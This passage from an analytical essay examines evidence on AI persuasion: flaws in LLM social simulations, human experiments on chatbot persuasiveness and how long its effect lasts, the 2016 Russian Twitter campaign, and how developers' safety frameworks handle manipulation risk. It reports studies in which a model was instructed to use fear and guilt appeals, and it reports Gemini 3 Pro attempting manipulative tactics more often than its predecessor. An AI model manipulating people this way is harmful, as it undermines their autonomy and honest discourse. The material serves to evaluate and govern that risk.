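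The table compares real and simulated people on two measures. The first is the rank correlation between belief and sharing, which is 1 if people who believe more always share more. The second is the fraction of the differences between people that a statistical model could predict from their profiles. The ranges for this second measure cover both belief and sharing, and for simulated people they also cover three ways of writing the prompt.

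| Survey | Belief and sharing, people | Belief and sharing, simulated | Predictable from profile, people | Predictable from profile, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.61 | 0.90–0.93 | 7–19% | 69–87% |
| Climate | 0.42 | 0.95–0.96 | 10–21% | 72–76% |
| Pandemic politics | 0.34 | 0.74–0.77 | 4–23% | 58–75% |

Part of this gap probably comes from averaging. Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of 13 model set-ups for each respondent, which removes random variation that a single person's answers still contain. This makes simulated people look more consistent than they would with any one model. Even after averaging, the simulated answers only weakly predicted the real person's answers. With the original prompt, the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.32 for belief and from 0.02 to 0.28 for sharing.

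The tight link between belief and sharing can bias a simulation's results in either direction. Among the climate respondents, 59% believed a claim about the Paris climate treaty, but only 24% were willing to share it. Even if everyone willing to share the claim also believed it, only 41% of believers would have been willing to share it. A simulation in which belief nearly always leads to sharing would overstate how far such a claim spreads.

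People sometimes share things they don't believe. Choi and colleagues cite a study in which participants shared 16% of headlines despite judging them inaccurate, and other work that traces sharing to entertainment or the wish to express an identity. Simulated people who share only what they believe would not pass on an outrageous rumour that real people share as a joke.

The simulated respondents' answers also depended too little on their social surroundings. Details about a person's discussion partners helped to predict belief and sharing in the human data, but removing those details made little or no difference in the simulated data, where attitudes such as trust in science were the strongest predictors. These are correlations from surveys, so they don't prove that friends change what people believe. If friends do, a simulation like this could miss influence that works by changing whom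 people talk to, which is close to what Schroeder and colleagues fear from AI swarms.

Yet simulated people can also follow a crowd too closely. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* describes a test on the simulated platform OASIS in which researchers gave a comment an initial like or dislike. The agents followed that first vote more strongly than real people do. Perhaps models overreact to a vote displayed next to a post and underreact to a circle of friends described in a profile. If so, whether a simulation overstates or understates conformity will depend on how the researcher presents social pressure.

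### When formatting decides the outcome

A simulation may match people in one test because of an incidental detail of its set-up. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, looked for this problem in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of ten rounds, two agents choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets three points if both cooperate and one point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five points and the other gets none.

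The researchers described each agent as a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. They wrote this description as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. With GPT-5.2, the cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with the bullet list than with the paragraph. The largest gaps between formats were about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so a test of DeepSeek alone would have suggested that formatting doesn't matter.

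Whether a simulated player's prompt is written as a paragraph or a bullet list doesn't correspond to anything in a human player, so a result that depends on it can't be evidence about people. This sensitivity can shift results in either direction, which makes both false alarms and missed risks more likely.

Ye and colleagues also simulated 100 users of a social network who disagreed about regulating AI. They compared three networks that differed slightly in how clustered users were by opinion at the start, and measured the share of interactions between users on the same side. The share was 46% in the least clustered network and 54% in the other two. It ranged from 69% to 76% depending on which camp's users held the best-connected positions. Showing users ten posts instead of five raised it from 54% to 57%. Changing how often users were active, or how many rounds they remembered, had no significant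 effect.

These echo-chamber results are less troubling than the formatting result. Clustering and feed size exist on real platforms, so a simulation should respond to them, and Ye and colleagues make this point about clustering. The feed-size effect is small, and they didn't adjust their tests for the number of comparisons. They also kept every user's opinion fixed, so the experiment concerns who interacts with whom and can't show whether a belief would spread.

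*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), by the same researchers, finds that testing a single agent before building a simulation with many agents is not a reliable way to find such faults. Interactions between agents amplified the effect of a change in presentation in some cases and dampened it in others, depending on the model and the change.

TRAILS is an audit that gives researchers a checklist of choices to vary before they draw a conclusion from a simulation. Some choices are part of the simulation itself, such as the model, the network or the memory rules. Others affect only the format, wording or order of the same information given to the model. The researcher states the claim in advance, varies the choices most likely to affect the result and then classifies the claim as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive.

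Stronger claims based on simulations need more auditing. Illustrating a possible dynamic takes modest evidence, though the result should not depend on a single prompt, random seed or model. Explaining why something happens takes more evidence, and recommending a policy takes the most. *IO Factory* falls short of even the lowest standard in one respect, because all its reported runs used the same model. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* used four models.

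This rule gives some support to treating positive and null results differently, because "this could happen" is a weaker claim than "this system is safe" and so needs less evidence. But the evidence needed depends on the claim, not on whether the result used to support it is positive or null. For example, a forecast that AI swarms will swing the next election needs as demanding an audit as a promise that they won't.

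Ye and colleagues consider the objection that simulations should only suggest hypotheses, because language models aren't people. They answer that researchers already use simulations to assess platform rules and public-health measures, and that findings which survive an audit deserve more weight than those that don't, though less than studies of people. This seems fair, but a result can survive every change of format and model because all the models share the same fault. If the simulated people change their opinions too often in every model, repeating the simulation with each model will reproduce the error.

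### How researchers usually check their simulations

Comparisons as close as the one by Pohl and colleagues are rare. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews how researchers check simulations that use language models. The review covered 35 studies, found through earlier surveys and a database search in March 2025, according to the preprint, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*

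Twelve of the studies used the judgment of experts, paid raters or other language models as a main check, often asking whether the agents seemed believable. Fourteen used a loose resemblance to some well-known social pattern, and 12 used a comparison with data from people. Some studies had more than one main check. Hardly any relied mainly on internal checks such as varying the settings. Larooij and Törnberg judge that even the most rigorous checks failed to establish that a simulation was accurate enough for its purpose.

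Believability is a poor guide to whether a simulation overstates or understates an effect. A rater who reads one conversation may find it natural that a character changes her mind, but can't tell from it whether 40% of characters do so when only 20% of people would. Checking only whether a simulation reproduces a known human pattern has a similar weakness. The agents on OASIS followed the crowd, as people do, and would have passed such a check. Only a comparison with human data showed that the effect was stronger in the agents than in people.

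The review is now more than a year old, and the later studies in this section follow its recommendations. Most still test individual parts of a simulation, such as whether a model responds to three comments as a real reader would. Those results don't establish that a simulation of 10,000 such readers would behave like a country.

### Does a claim of possibility need realistic people?

Defenders of positive results reply that exaggeration doesn't matter if the claim is only that a harm could happen. The standard Larooij and Törnberg apply seems to allow this, since it calls for as much accuracy as the purpose requires, and showing that a harm is possible requires less accuracy than forecasting an election.

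The reply is right about single steps that researchers have already observed in people. The participants in Pohl and colleagues' experiment changed some of their opinions after reading three comments, so researchers can assume in a simulation that comments sometimes change minds, even if they don't get the size of the effect exactly right. But the evidence that comments can change minds then comes from the experiment on people, not the simulation.

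Known errors in a simulation can't explain a result that they work against. For example, if models tend towards neutral answers but a campaign still drives a simulated population to the extremes, that tendency can't have produced the split. Some other fault still could have, but critics would have to name one that pushes answers towards the extremes.

When a claim spreads from person to person, however, a small exaggeration at each step can change whether the claim dies out or keeps spreading, not just the size of the result. Suppose that everyone who shares a claim reaches four people who haven't heard it, and that half of them believe it. If 40% of believers share it, roughly the ceiling for the Paris treaty claim, each sharer produces 4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 new ones, and the claim dies out after about five sharers in all. If simulated believers shared it 90% of the time, each sharer would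 produce 1.8 new ones, and the claim would spread until it ran out of people to reach. Whether simulated people really share that often has to be measured, because belief and sharing can be closely correlated even when people share little overall.

The reply also fails if simulated people change their answers for a reason that doesn't apply to real people. Pohl and colleagues suspect that models trained to follow instructions change their answers partly because the prompt mentions that they may. They didn't test this, but it would be easy to test. A researcher could show the agents three comments about gardening and ask again about basic income. If the agents changed their answers as much as before, a wave of changing opinions in the simulation would reflect the repeated question rather than persuasion, and would show only that the harm is conceivable.

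## Experiments on people and records of real campaigns

To simulate AI persuasion, a researcher needs to know how much a message persuades its reader, how long the effect lasts and how many people the message reaches. Experiments on people can measure the first two. Data on the third can come only from records of real campaigns, which are much scarcer.

### What one conversation can do

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and then rated it again. The persuader was a human or an AI model, and nobody told the participants which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

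The AI models moved average agreement by about 13 points more than the control chat. Random laypeople moved it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. After eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, 43 of the debaters reached 9.7 points. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

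These experiments show directly that a text conversation with an AI can change people's minds. They also suggest why, which affects how a modeller can use the measured effect. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its checkable claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12, and the number of such claims closely predicted persuasion across all the groups.

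A social media post has room for one or two such claims. Posts in Usman and Williamson's simulation, for example, were limited to 180 characters. A modeller who gave each post a 13-point effect would be assuming that one short post persuades as much as a long conversation full of facts.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were wrong. This is a reason to doubt the null result for false news in *MOSAIC*, where simulated users reacted far more to true posts than to false ones. But a wrong figure in the middle of a conversation may be harder to spot than a false headline.

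In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control chat. Canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven years increased the average by 7 pence.

### What AI adds to one-sided text

The Google DeepMind studies that King announced used a tougher comparison. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. The control group read a set of cards that favoured one side, so the comparison measures the effect of a conversation with the AI beyond that of reading slanted text.

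Participants marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then either turned over the cards or exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for facial recognition by the police. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. The table shows how many of the people who started on the opposite side switched to the side that the cards or the model favoured, calculated from the counts and odds ratios that Akbulut and colleagues report.

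| Topic | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The differences between topics are partly due to the cards. The health cards were written as user reviews and changed more minds than the cards on other topics, which left less room for the AI to add to their effect. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other topics.

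The cards probably persuaded some people too, so the gap between the AI and the cards is likely smaller than the gap between an AI campaign and no campaign. Olejnik and colleagues compare runs of *IO Factory* with and without a campaign, so to check the size of their result they would need an effect measured against no persuasion, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

The effects on behaviour were smaller. On public policy, about 40% of the people who talked to the AI signed a petition for its side, compared with 34% of those who read the cards. About 15% gave part of their bonus to a fictitious campaign group, compared with 12%, but this difference could be due to chance. In the finance study, 60–62% staked a bonus on their chosen investments, compared with 52%. On health, the AI had no detectable effect on behaviour.

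The AI that raised money for Save the Children did much better, perhaps because it asked for the donation directly. In the policy study, the model argued about an issue and the request for money came afterwards. A modeller therefore can't convert changed opinions into donations or votes at one fixed rate.

More manipulation did not reliably lead to more persuasion. In the policy study, telling the model to manipulate raised the share of its replies that contained a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not detectably increase the number of people who changed their minds. Akbulut and colleagues also ran the policy conversations with language models playing the participants. The shares were higher in these conversations, at 22.3% without the instruction to manipulate and 64.5% with it. They think this is probably because simulated participants talk differently from real ones, although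 they could also prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would read the result. If simulated participants do cause the model to manipulate more, a swarm in a language-model population may behave differently from the same swarm among humans.

Results in India also differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. But these comparisons pool the people who talked to the AI with those who read the cards. They therefore show that Indian participants responded differently to the study as a whole, but not whether the AI was more or less persuasive in India.

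### How long the effect lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants in September 2026, and 2,782 people rated the same policies again, a median of ten months after the conversation. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When people in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

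Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, measured persistence over a shorter period. A chatbot running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that American state colleges charge local residents. The share of participants who supported this rose by about 13 percentage points, and five weeks later the effect was about 5 points.

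If an effect shrinks by the same fraction every week, a fall from 13 to 5 in five weeks means it halves about every three and a half weeks, so almost nothing would be left after ten months. A fall from 12.9 to 1.9 in ten months means it halves about every three and a half months. The studies used different models, topics, countries and questions, which may explain the difference. Or persuasion may fade quickly at first and then slowly, in which case a simulation with a single decay rate would be wrong either early or late.

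The rate also depends on how researchers measure the effect. Chen and colleagues' chatbot kept 57% of its initial effect after five weeks when measured by the average of three related questions, each with a five-point scale, but about 38% when measured by the share of supporters on the single question.

Both rates conflict with *IO Factory*, whose formula doesn't include forgetting. The omission may not matter much in a simulation of the last week before an election, since a belief only has to last until the vote, but it matters a great deal in a simulation of slowly declining trust in the courts. The result of that longer simulation will also depend on whether repeated conversations renew the effect or add to it, which Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research.

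### From a paid participant to a population

A 13-point effect does not apply to a whole country, because most people in it never have the conversation. Chen and colleagues follow the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments skip the first step by paying people to take part.

Chen and colleagues tested how hard the first step is by advertising a conversation with their chatbot on Meta's platforms and offering $1 for taking part. The advertisement reached 8,253 users, of whom 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

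If a campaign showed the same advertisement to a million adults, about 8,800 would have a conversation at that rate. If the chatbot's effect after five weeks was 5 points, the campaign would gain about 440 supporters, or 0.04% of the million. Applying the immediate effect of 13 points to all million adults would predict 130,000 new supporters, almost 300 times as many.

Even 440 may be too high, because the calculation assumes that people who respond to an advertisement are as persuadable as paid survey participants. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of an effect measured in a survey experiment would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The question was about YouTube advertisements that viewers can't skip, so a modeller has no good reason to apply the same discount to chatbots.

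The study's cost comparison is of limited use because it treats the two methods unequally. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48–74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertising. They counted only 1% of the advertising effect measured in the experiment, the lowest of the experts' estimates, but all of the chatbot's effect. They acknowledge that this may overstate how persuasive the chatbot is. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

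An AI system that people already use can reach them more easily. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that slanted its chatbot's answers, or an intruder who did so, would already have an audience. But these users mostly want help with something other than politics, so the effect of a 14-minute political argument may not carry over to them.

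A swarm on social media can also reach people who never agreed to a conversation, because its posts appear in their feeds. But those posts lack most of the length and detail that made the AI persuasive in the experiments. A simulation that gave posts in a feed the same effect as a long conversation would therefore overestimate the swarm's influence.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI appears to do little to limit its persuasiveness, though modellers might expect it to help. Chen and colleagues' chatbot introduced itself to some participants as a human and to others as an AI, and was equally persuasive either way. Modellers would need other evidence to justify a simulation in which people stop listening once they learn that an account is artificial.

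### The Russian campaign of 2016

The most detailed field evidence concerns the Russian operation on Twitter before the 2016 American election. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the election campaign and matched their answers to the posts that appeared in their feeds. They counted a post in someone's feed as exposure, whether or not the person read it.

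An estimated 32 million Americans had at least one of the operation's posts in their feeds in the eight months before the election, but 10% of the respondents accounted for 98% of the exposure. During the last month, respondents' feeds contained an average of four of these posts a day, alongside 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. In a typical week, more than half the respondents saw none. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did, so the operation mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

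By election day, 75–80% of exposure to the posts came from retweets, mainly by ordinary accounts that the respondents followed. A modeller who measured influence by counting reshares would therefore have judged the operation a success, but Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between seeing the posts and any change in attitudes or votes.

This null result is informative because Eady and colleagues calculated which effects it rules out. The data excluded a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of 18 measures, which covered people's positions on political issues and how far apart they thought the candidates were. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30 points (an invented but reasonable figure), a shift of up to 6 points would still be possible.

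The largest shift in *IO Factory* was 0.336 points on a 10-point scale, or 3.4 points out of 100. An effect of that size from a real campaign could have gone undetected in the 2016 data, so the field result doesn't contradict the simulated one. The two results also concern different beliefs, because the largest shift in *IO Factory* was in trust in public institutions, which Eady and colleagues did not examine.

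For votes, the best estimate was a loss of 0.18 percentage points for Trump, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78. A gain of 0.78 points is about the size of Trump's margin in Wisconsin, 0.77 points, although Hillary Clinton would have had to win other states too to win the election. The study was also observational, and people who saw the posts differed from those who didn't. Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers over time, but they stress that they still can't confidently call the relationships causal.

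### Does a field null confirm a simulated null?

An AI campaign's failure in a simulation may have a different cause from the 2016 result, even though the two agree. The Russian posts in 2016 mostly reached a small group of people who already agreed with them, whereas Usman and Williamson's simulated people all saw the same number of hostile posts. The 2016 data can't confirm Usman and Williamson's null result, because Eady and colleagues did not compare an argument from several accounts with the same argument from one.

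AI could remove the limits the Russian operation faced because it relied on human staff, but it would not obviously remove the other obstacles, such as limited attention, settled opinions and the large number of posts from news media and politicians. The 2016 evidence gives some support to a simulation in which influence fails to spread because the feed is crowded. If influence fails because the simulated operators write unconvincing posts, the 2016 evidence has little bearing on what a better writer could do.

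Eady and colleagues could only count posts from accounts already linked to an influence campaign. If other accounts escaped detection, some people who appeared unexposed had seen the campaign, which could hide part of its effect. The wider historical record has a similar gap, because clumsy campaigns are probably easier to catch than skilful ones, so the known cases may understate what a campaign can achieve. But a campaign that reaches a large share of a country is hard to hide, which makes it less likely that many huge successes have gone unnoticed.

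Records of AI-enabled campaigns would be a closer match. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI systems to exchange messages with voters and the wider public. Their sources include a September 2026 report by the AI developer Anthropic on misuse of its models. They cite these reports to show that such campaigns exist, but give no figures for how many people the conversations reached or persuaded.

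AI developers are not well placed to fill this gap alone. A developer can see what its model wrote for a customer, but usually can't see who read the text on another company's platform or whether they changed their minds. Measuring that would take a study like Eady and colleagues', which would need a list of the campaign's accounts and survey answers matched to respondents' feeds. Platforms, developers and survey researchers would each have to contribute part of the data.

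### What a modeller can take from each study

The table lists the numbers that a modeller could use and the main restriction on each. Researchers could also use these numbers to build an estimate that deliberately errs on the side of overstating harm.

| Source | What it supplies | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Effect size: about 13 points out of 100 per conversation. Decay: 12.9 to 1.9 points in about ten months | Paid participants in long text conversations |
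| Akbulut and colleagues | Effect size: what AI adds to one-sided text, for both beliefs and actions | No group without any persuasion |
| Chen and colleagues | Decay: 13 to 5 points in five weeks. Reach: 73 conversations from 8,253 people who saw an advertisement | One policy issue for the decay rate, and one small advertising test for the reach |
| Eady and colleagues | Reach: how unevenly a real campaign's posts were distributed. A historical case to reproduce | Human-run campaign on one platform |

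A modeller could use 2016 as a historical test case by giving the simulated operators the tactics and resources of the real ones, without setting the outcome in advance. In a good simulation, exposure should be concentrated among a few strong partisans and come mostly through retweets, and votes should change little or not at all. A large swing to Trump would be evidence that the simulator was raising a false alarm.

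A simulator whose people never change their minds would also produce no change in votes, so the same simulated people should also be tested on a case where persuasion is known to have worked. After a 14-minute argument with an AI, their average agreement should rise by about 13 points, and most of that gain should be gone ten months later.

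## Who bears the burden of proof

If researchers knew a simulator's error rates, they could work out how far a null result lowers the probability of harm. To decide whether to release the AI system, they would also need to know how bad a mistake would be.

People arguing about AI persuasion often confuse these two questions. Someone who says a null result "proves nothing" may mean that it barely changes the probability of harm, which is a claim about the simulator. Or they may mean that the remaining probability of harm is too high to accept, which is a claim about the stakes and can be true even if the simulator is excellent.

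### When a null result changes the decision

Suppose a restriction on an AI system causes society a loss of 1 unit but prevents a loss of 20 units if the harm is real. If the probability of harm is p, the restriction prevents an average loss of 20p, so it is worthwhile when 20p is greater than 1, which means p is above 5%. In general, a restriction that causes a loss of C and prevents a loss of L if the harm is real is worthwhile when p is greater than C/L.

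In the earlier example, a null result from Simulator A lowered the probability of harm from 30% to 12.5%. This is still above the 5% cut-off, so the restriction should stay. It prevents an average loss of 2.5 units and causes a loss of 1. If the loss from harm were only 5 units, the cut-off would be 20%, and the same null result would be enough to lift the restriction, which would prevent an average loss of only 0.625 units.

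The table repeats the calculation for other losses, and for Simulator B, whose null result lowered the probability only to 24%.

| Loss averted, for a restriction that costs 1 | Cut-off | Before any run (30%) | After a null from A (12.5%) | After a null from B (24%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |
| 5 | 20% | Restrict | Don't restrict | Restrict |
| 4 | 25% | Restrict | Don't restrict | Don't restrict |
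| 3 | 33% | Don't restrict | Don't restrict | Don't restrict |

With a loss of 3, a positive result from Simulator A would raise the probability to 35.5%, just enough to justify the restriction. So only a positive result can change the decision when the loss is 3, and only a null result can change it when the loss is 5. When the loss is 20, neither result can change it, so there is no reason to run Simulator A for this decision.

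If the loss is 20, a null result would justify lifting the restriction only if it were about eight times as likely when the harm is absent as when it is present. To reach that ratio with the false-alarm rate still at 70%, Simulator A's miss rate would have to fall from 10% to below about 3.7%.

A cautious regulator facing a loss of 20 will therefore restrict the system whatever the simulation shows. The regulator can do this and still learn from a null result, as long as it accepts that the probability has dropped from 30% to 12.5%. It applies a double standard if it counts a positive result as evidence but denies that a null result changes the probability.

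The calculation assumes that the restriction always works. If there is a 50% chance that a propagandist could do the same damage with another company's unrestricted model, the restriction averts a loss of only 10 on average, and the cut-off rises to 10%. With a 75% chance, the cut-off is 20%, and the null result from Simulator A is again enough. Google makes a similar allowance in its Frontier Safety Framework. When one of its models reaches a dangerous level of capability, Google considers whether other public models are as capable and less well protected, because releasing its own model would then add less risk.

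Nobody knows the real loss from a manipulated election or a decade of falling trust in the courts, and the figures of 20 and 5 are invented. Two people who agree about what a simulation showed can still disagree about the restriction because one puts the loss at 20 and the other at 5, and more simulations of whether influence spreads will not settle that disagreement.

### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is philosophers of science's term for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so scientists have to decide how strong the evidence must be, and that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that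 a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

Richard Jeffrey replied a few years later that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do. In the calculation above, for example, the modeller supplies the 12.5% and the regulator supplies the 20 or the 5. Rudner had already considered this answer. He thought that a scientist who settles on a probability is still accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value, and could be wrong about it.

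Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), added that scientists face such choices long before they reach a conclusion. In one of her cases, research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes it less likely that a real danger goes unnoticed, but more likely that regulators restrict something harmless.

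Modellers of AI persuasion face many choices like those about the borderline slides. One is what value to give λ, the uncalibrated rate of belief change in *IO Factory*. A modeller who can't decide between two values might pick the higher one for fear of missing a real danger, or the lower one for fear of causing a panic.

If the modeller doesn't disclose the reason for choosing a value, the same worry can count twice. For example, the modeller picks the higher value out of caution and reports a 12.5% probability of harm, where the lower value would have given 4%. The regulator, also out of caution, applies a 5% cut-off and keeps the restriction. Neither may notice that the modeller's choice of value decided the outcome. Reporting the result for both values avoids this and preserves most of Jeffrey's division of labour, though the modeller still has to choose which values to report.

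### Four conventions

Institutions usually rely on a convention that settles in advance who has to prove what, and they rarely calculate a cut-off from scratch. Depending on the convention, the same null result from a simulation can count for a great deal or for almost nothing.

Significance testing starts from the assumption that there is no effect. Researchers usually reject that assumption only if data at least as extreme as theirs would turn up less than 5% of the time without an effect. When they plan a study, they often accept a 20% chance of missing an effect of the size they are looking for. The accepted risk of a miss is then four times that of a false alarm, which suits journal editors trying to avoid publishing flukes better than it suits regulators trying to prevent disasters.

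Under this convention, a null result leaves the assumption of no effect in place whether the study was large or small, so a developer who wanted to find no effect would have reason to run a small one. The remedy is to report which effects the data rule out, as Eady and colleagues did for the Russian campaign. The opposite abuse is easier with simulations, because extra runs take little effort and enough of them will make almost any nonzero difference statistically significant, even one far too small to matter.

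The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A simulation that finds no effect never provides full certainty, so it can't justify postponing such measures on its own. But the principle applies only once someone has identified a threat, and a simulation that finds an effect may be enough for that. The usual way of treating simulations of AI persuasion is closest to this convention.

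The words "cost-effective" allow a calculation like the one above. Stricter versions of the principle omit them and forbid an activity until its supporters prove it harmless. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and other critics object that such a rule can forbid every option, because restrictions do harm too. For example, a ban on persuasive AI would also stop a chatbot from talking people out of a dangerous medical belief.

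A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. A simulation that finds no harm is admissible evidence, but it supports the case only once the developer argues that the simulation would have revealed the harm if the system could cause it. If nobody knows how often the simulator misses real harm, that counts against the developer, whereas under significance testing it would count against whoever was claiming harm.

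The last convention is the early-warning threshold. A developer picks a test score somewhat below the level it considers dangerous and treats the risk as acceptable until a model reaches that score. A null result counts for more under this convention than under the others, because it is enough for the model to pass. This is reasonable if the test is sensitive and the threshold is low enough to give the developer time to respond. If the test misses most of the dangerous models, the convention allows the developer to release them.

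### What Google asks about manipulation

Version 3.1 of Google's framework (April 2026) combines an early-warning threshold with a safety case. Google requires a safety case before an external release only if the model has reached a critical level, at which it could contribute to severe harm. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the safety case reviews as detailed analyses of how Google has reduced the risks to manageable levels. The burden of proof is therefore first on whoever thinks the model is dangerous, and it moves to Google once the model reaches a critical level.

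The first stage is more cautious than it sounds, for two reasons. Google sets alert thresholds below the critical levels, and it assesses a model more closely if the model reaches an alert threshold. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company also allows a safety margin for the limits of its tests. It adds safeguards if it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level.

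Version 3.1 also introduced a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. This tier covers risks such as chemical and biological weapons and models that can evade oversight, but Google has not yet extended it to manipulation. A campaign that slightly lowered trust in the courts might cause significant harm and still fall outside the framework.

The Gemini 3 Pro report describes a manipulation test much like the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Its 610 participants either talked to a model or read flashcards. The models did better than the flashcards on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro did not differ significantly from its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and neither came near the alert threshold.

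The comparison found no significant difference between the two models, but it could easily have missed a modest one. Even if all 421 people in the conversation group had talked to one model and another 421 to the other, and about half had changed their minds, a conventional test would miss a true difference of 10 percentage points nearly one time in five, and a difference of 5 points about 70% of the time. The result therefore makes a large jump in persuasiveness between the models unlikely, but it doesn't establish that they are equally persuasive. The distance from the alert threshold is a better reason for Google's verdict than the lack of a significant difference.

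Google also used a simulated person in this assessment: a chatbot played a user making a decision, and Google counted how often Gemini tried a manipulative tactic. Gemini 3 Pro did so more often than its predecessor. Google DeepMind states that this test gives no information on whether the attempts work, and bases its verdict mainly on the experiment with people.

The verdict was similar in August 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), which summarizes the model's tests, reports some ability to influence people in one-on-one conversations, but below the alert threshold. It adds that the tests may not bring out everything the model can do, and that attackers could use the model at scale if there were no safeguards. The second caveat describes what a swarm would do. One-on-one experiments can't measure that, but researchers could at least try to with a social simulation.

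Google has since announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, with a 217-page safety report. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the report's summary, which lists three capability levels that Google can't rule out the model approaching. They concern cyber attacks, biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight, but not manipulation.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, points out that Google promises to involve external parties only "as needed" and doesn't say who can block a release. thezvi complains that developers across the industry increasingly run many tests and then form an overall judgment, which works if they take safety seriously and fails completely if they don't. Their seriousness matters more for a null result than for a positive one,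 because a company that wants to release a model has little reason to look hard for flaws in a test the model has passed.

### OpenAI and the European Union

The iTnews article *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and decided to stop assessing its models before release for the ability to persuade or manipulate people. OpenAI would look for manipulation after release instead.

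OpenAI's reason was that the framework is for severe harms and persuasion doesn't meet the conditions for inclusion. Under the revised framework, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm has to be immediate or impossible to undo. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

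These conditions put the burden on whoever believes in the risk. Requiring that a risk be measurable is sensible for a framework built on tests, but if developers don't track a risk because they can't measure it well, they have less reason to work on measuring it. The last condition also fits persuasion poorly, because a slow loss of trust in the courts isn't immediate, and nobody knows whether a country could undo it.

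Monitoring after release can still be the right choice if it catches harm early enough. In the earlier calculation, suppose the harm would mean a loss of 20, but monitoring would prevent three quarters of it. Waiting then risks a loss of only 5, so the cut-off for restricting the model in advance rises from 5% to 20%. A null result that leaves the probability at 12.5% is then enough to justify a release. Google argues similarly against very costly security for manipulative models, on the grounds that the harm would come more slowly and society could defend itself.

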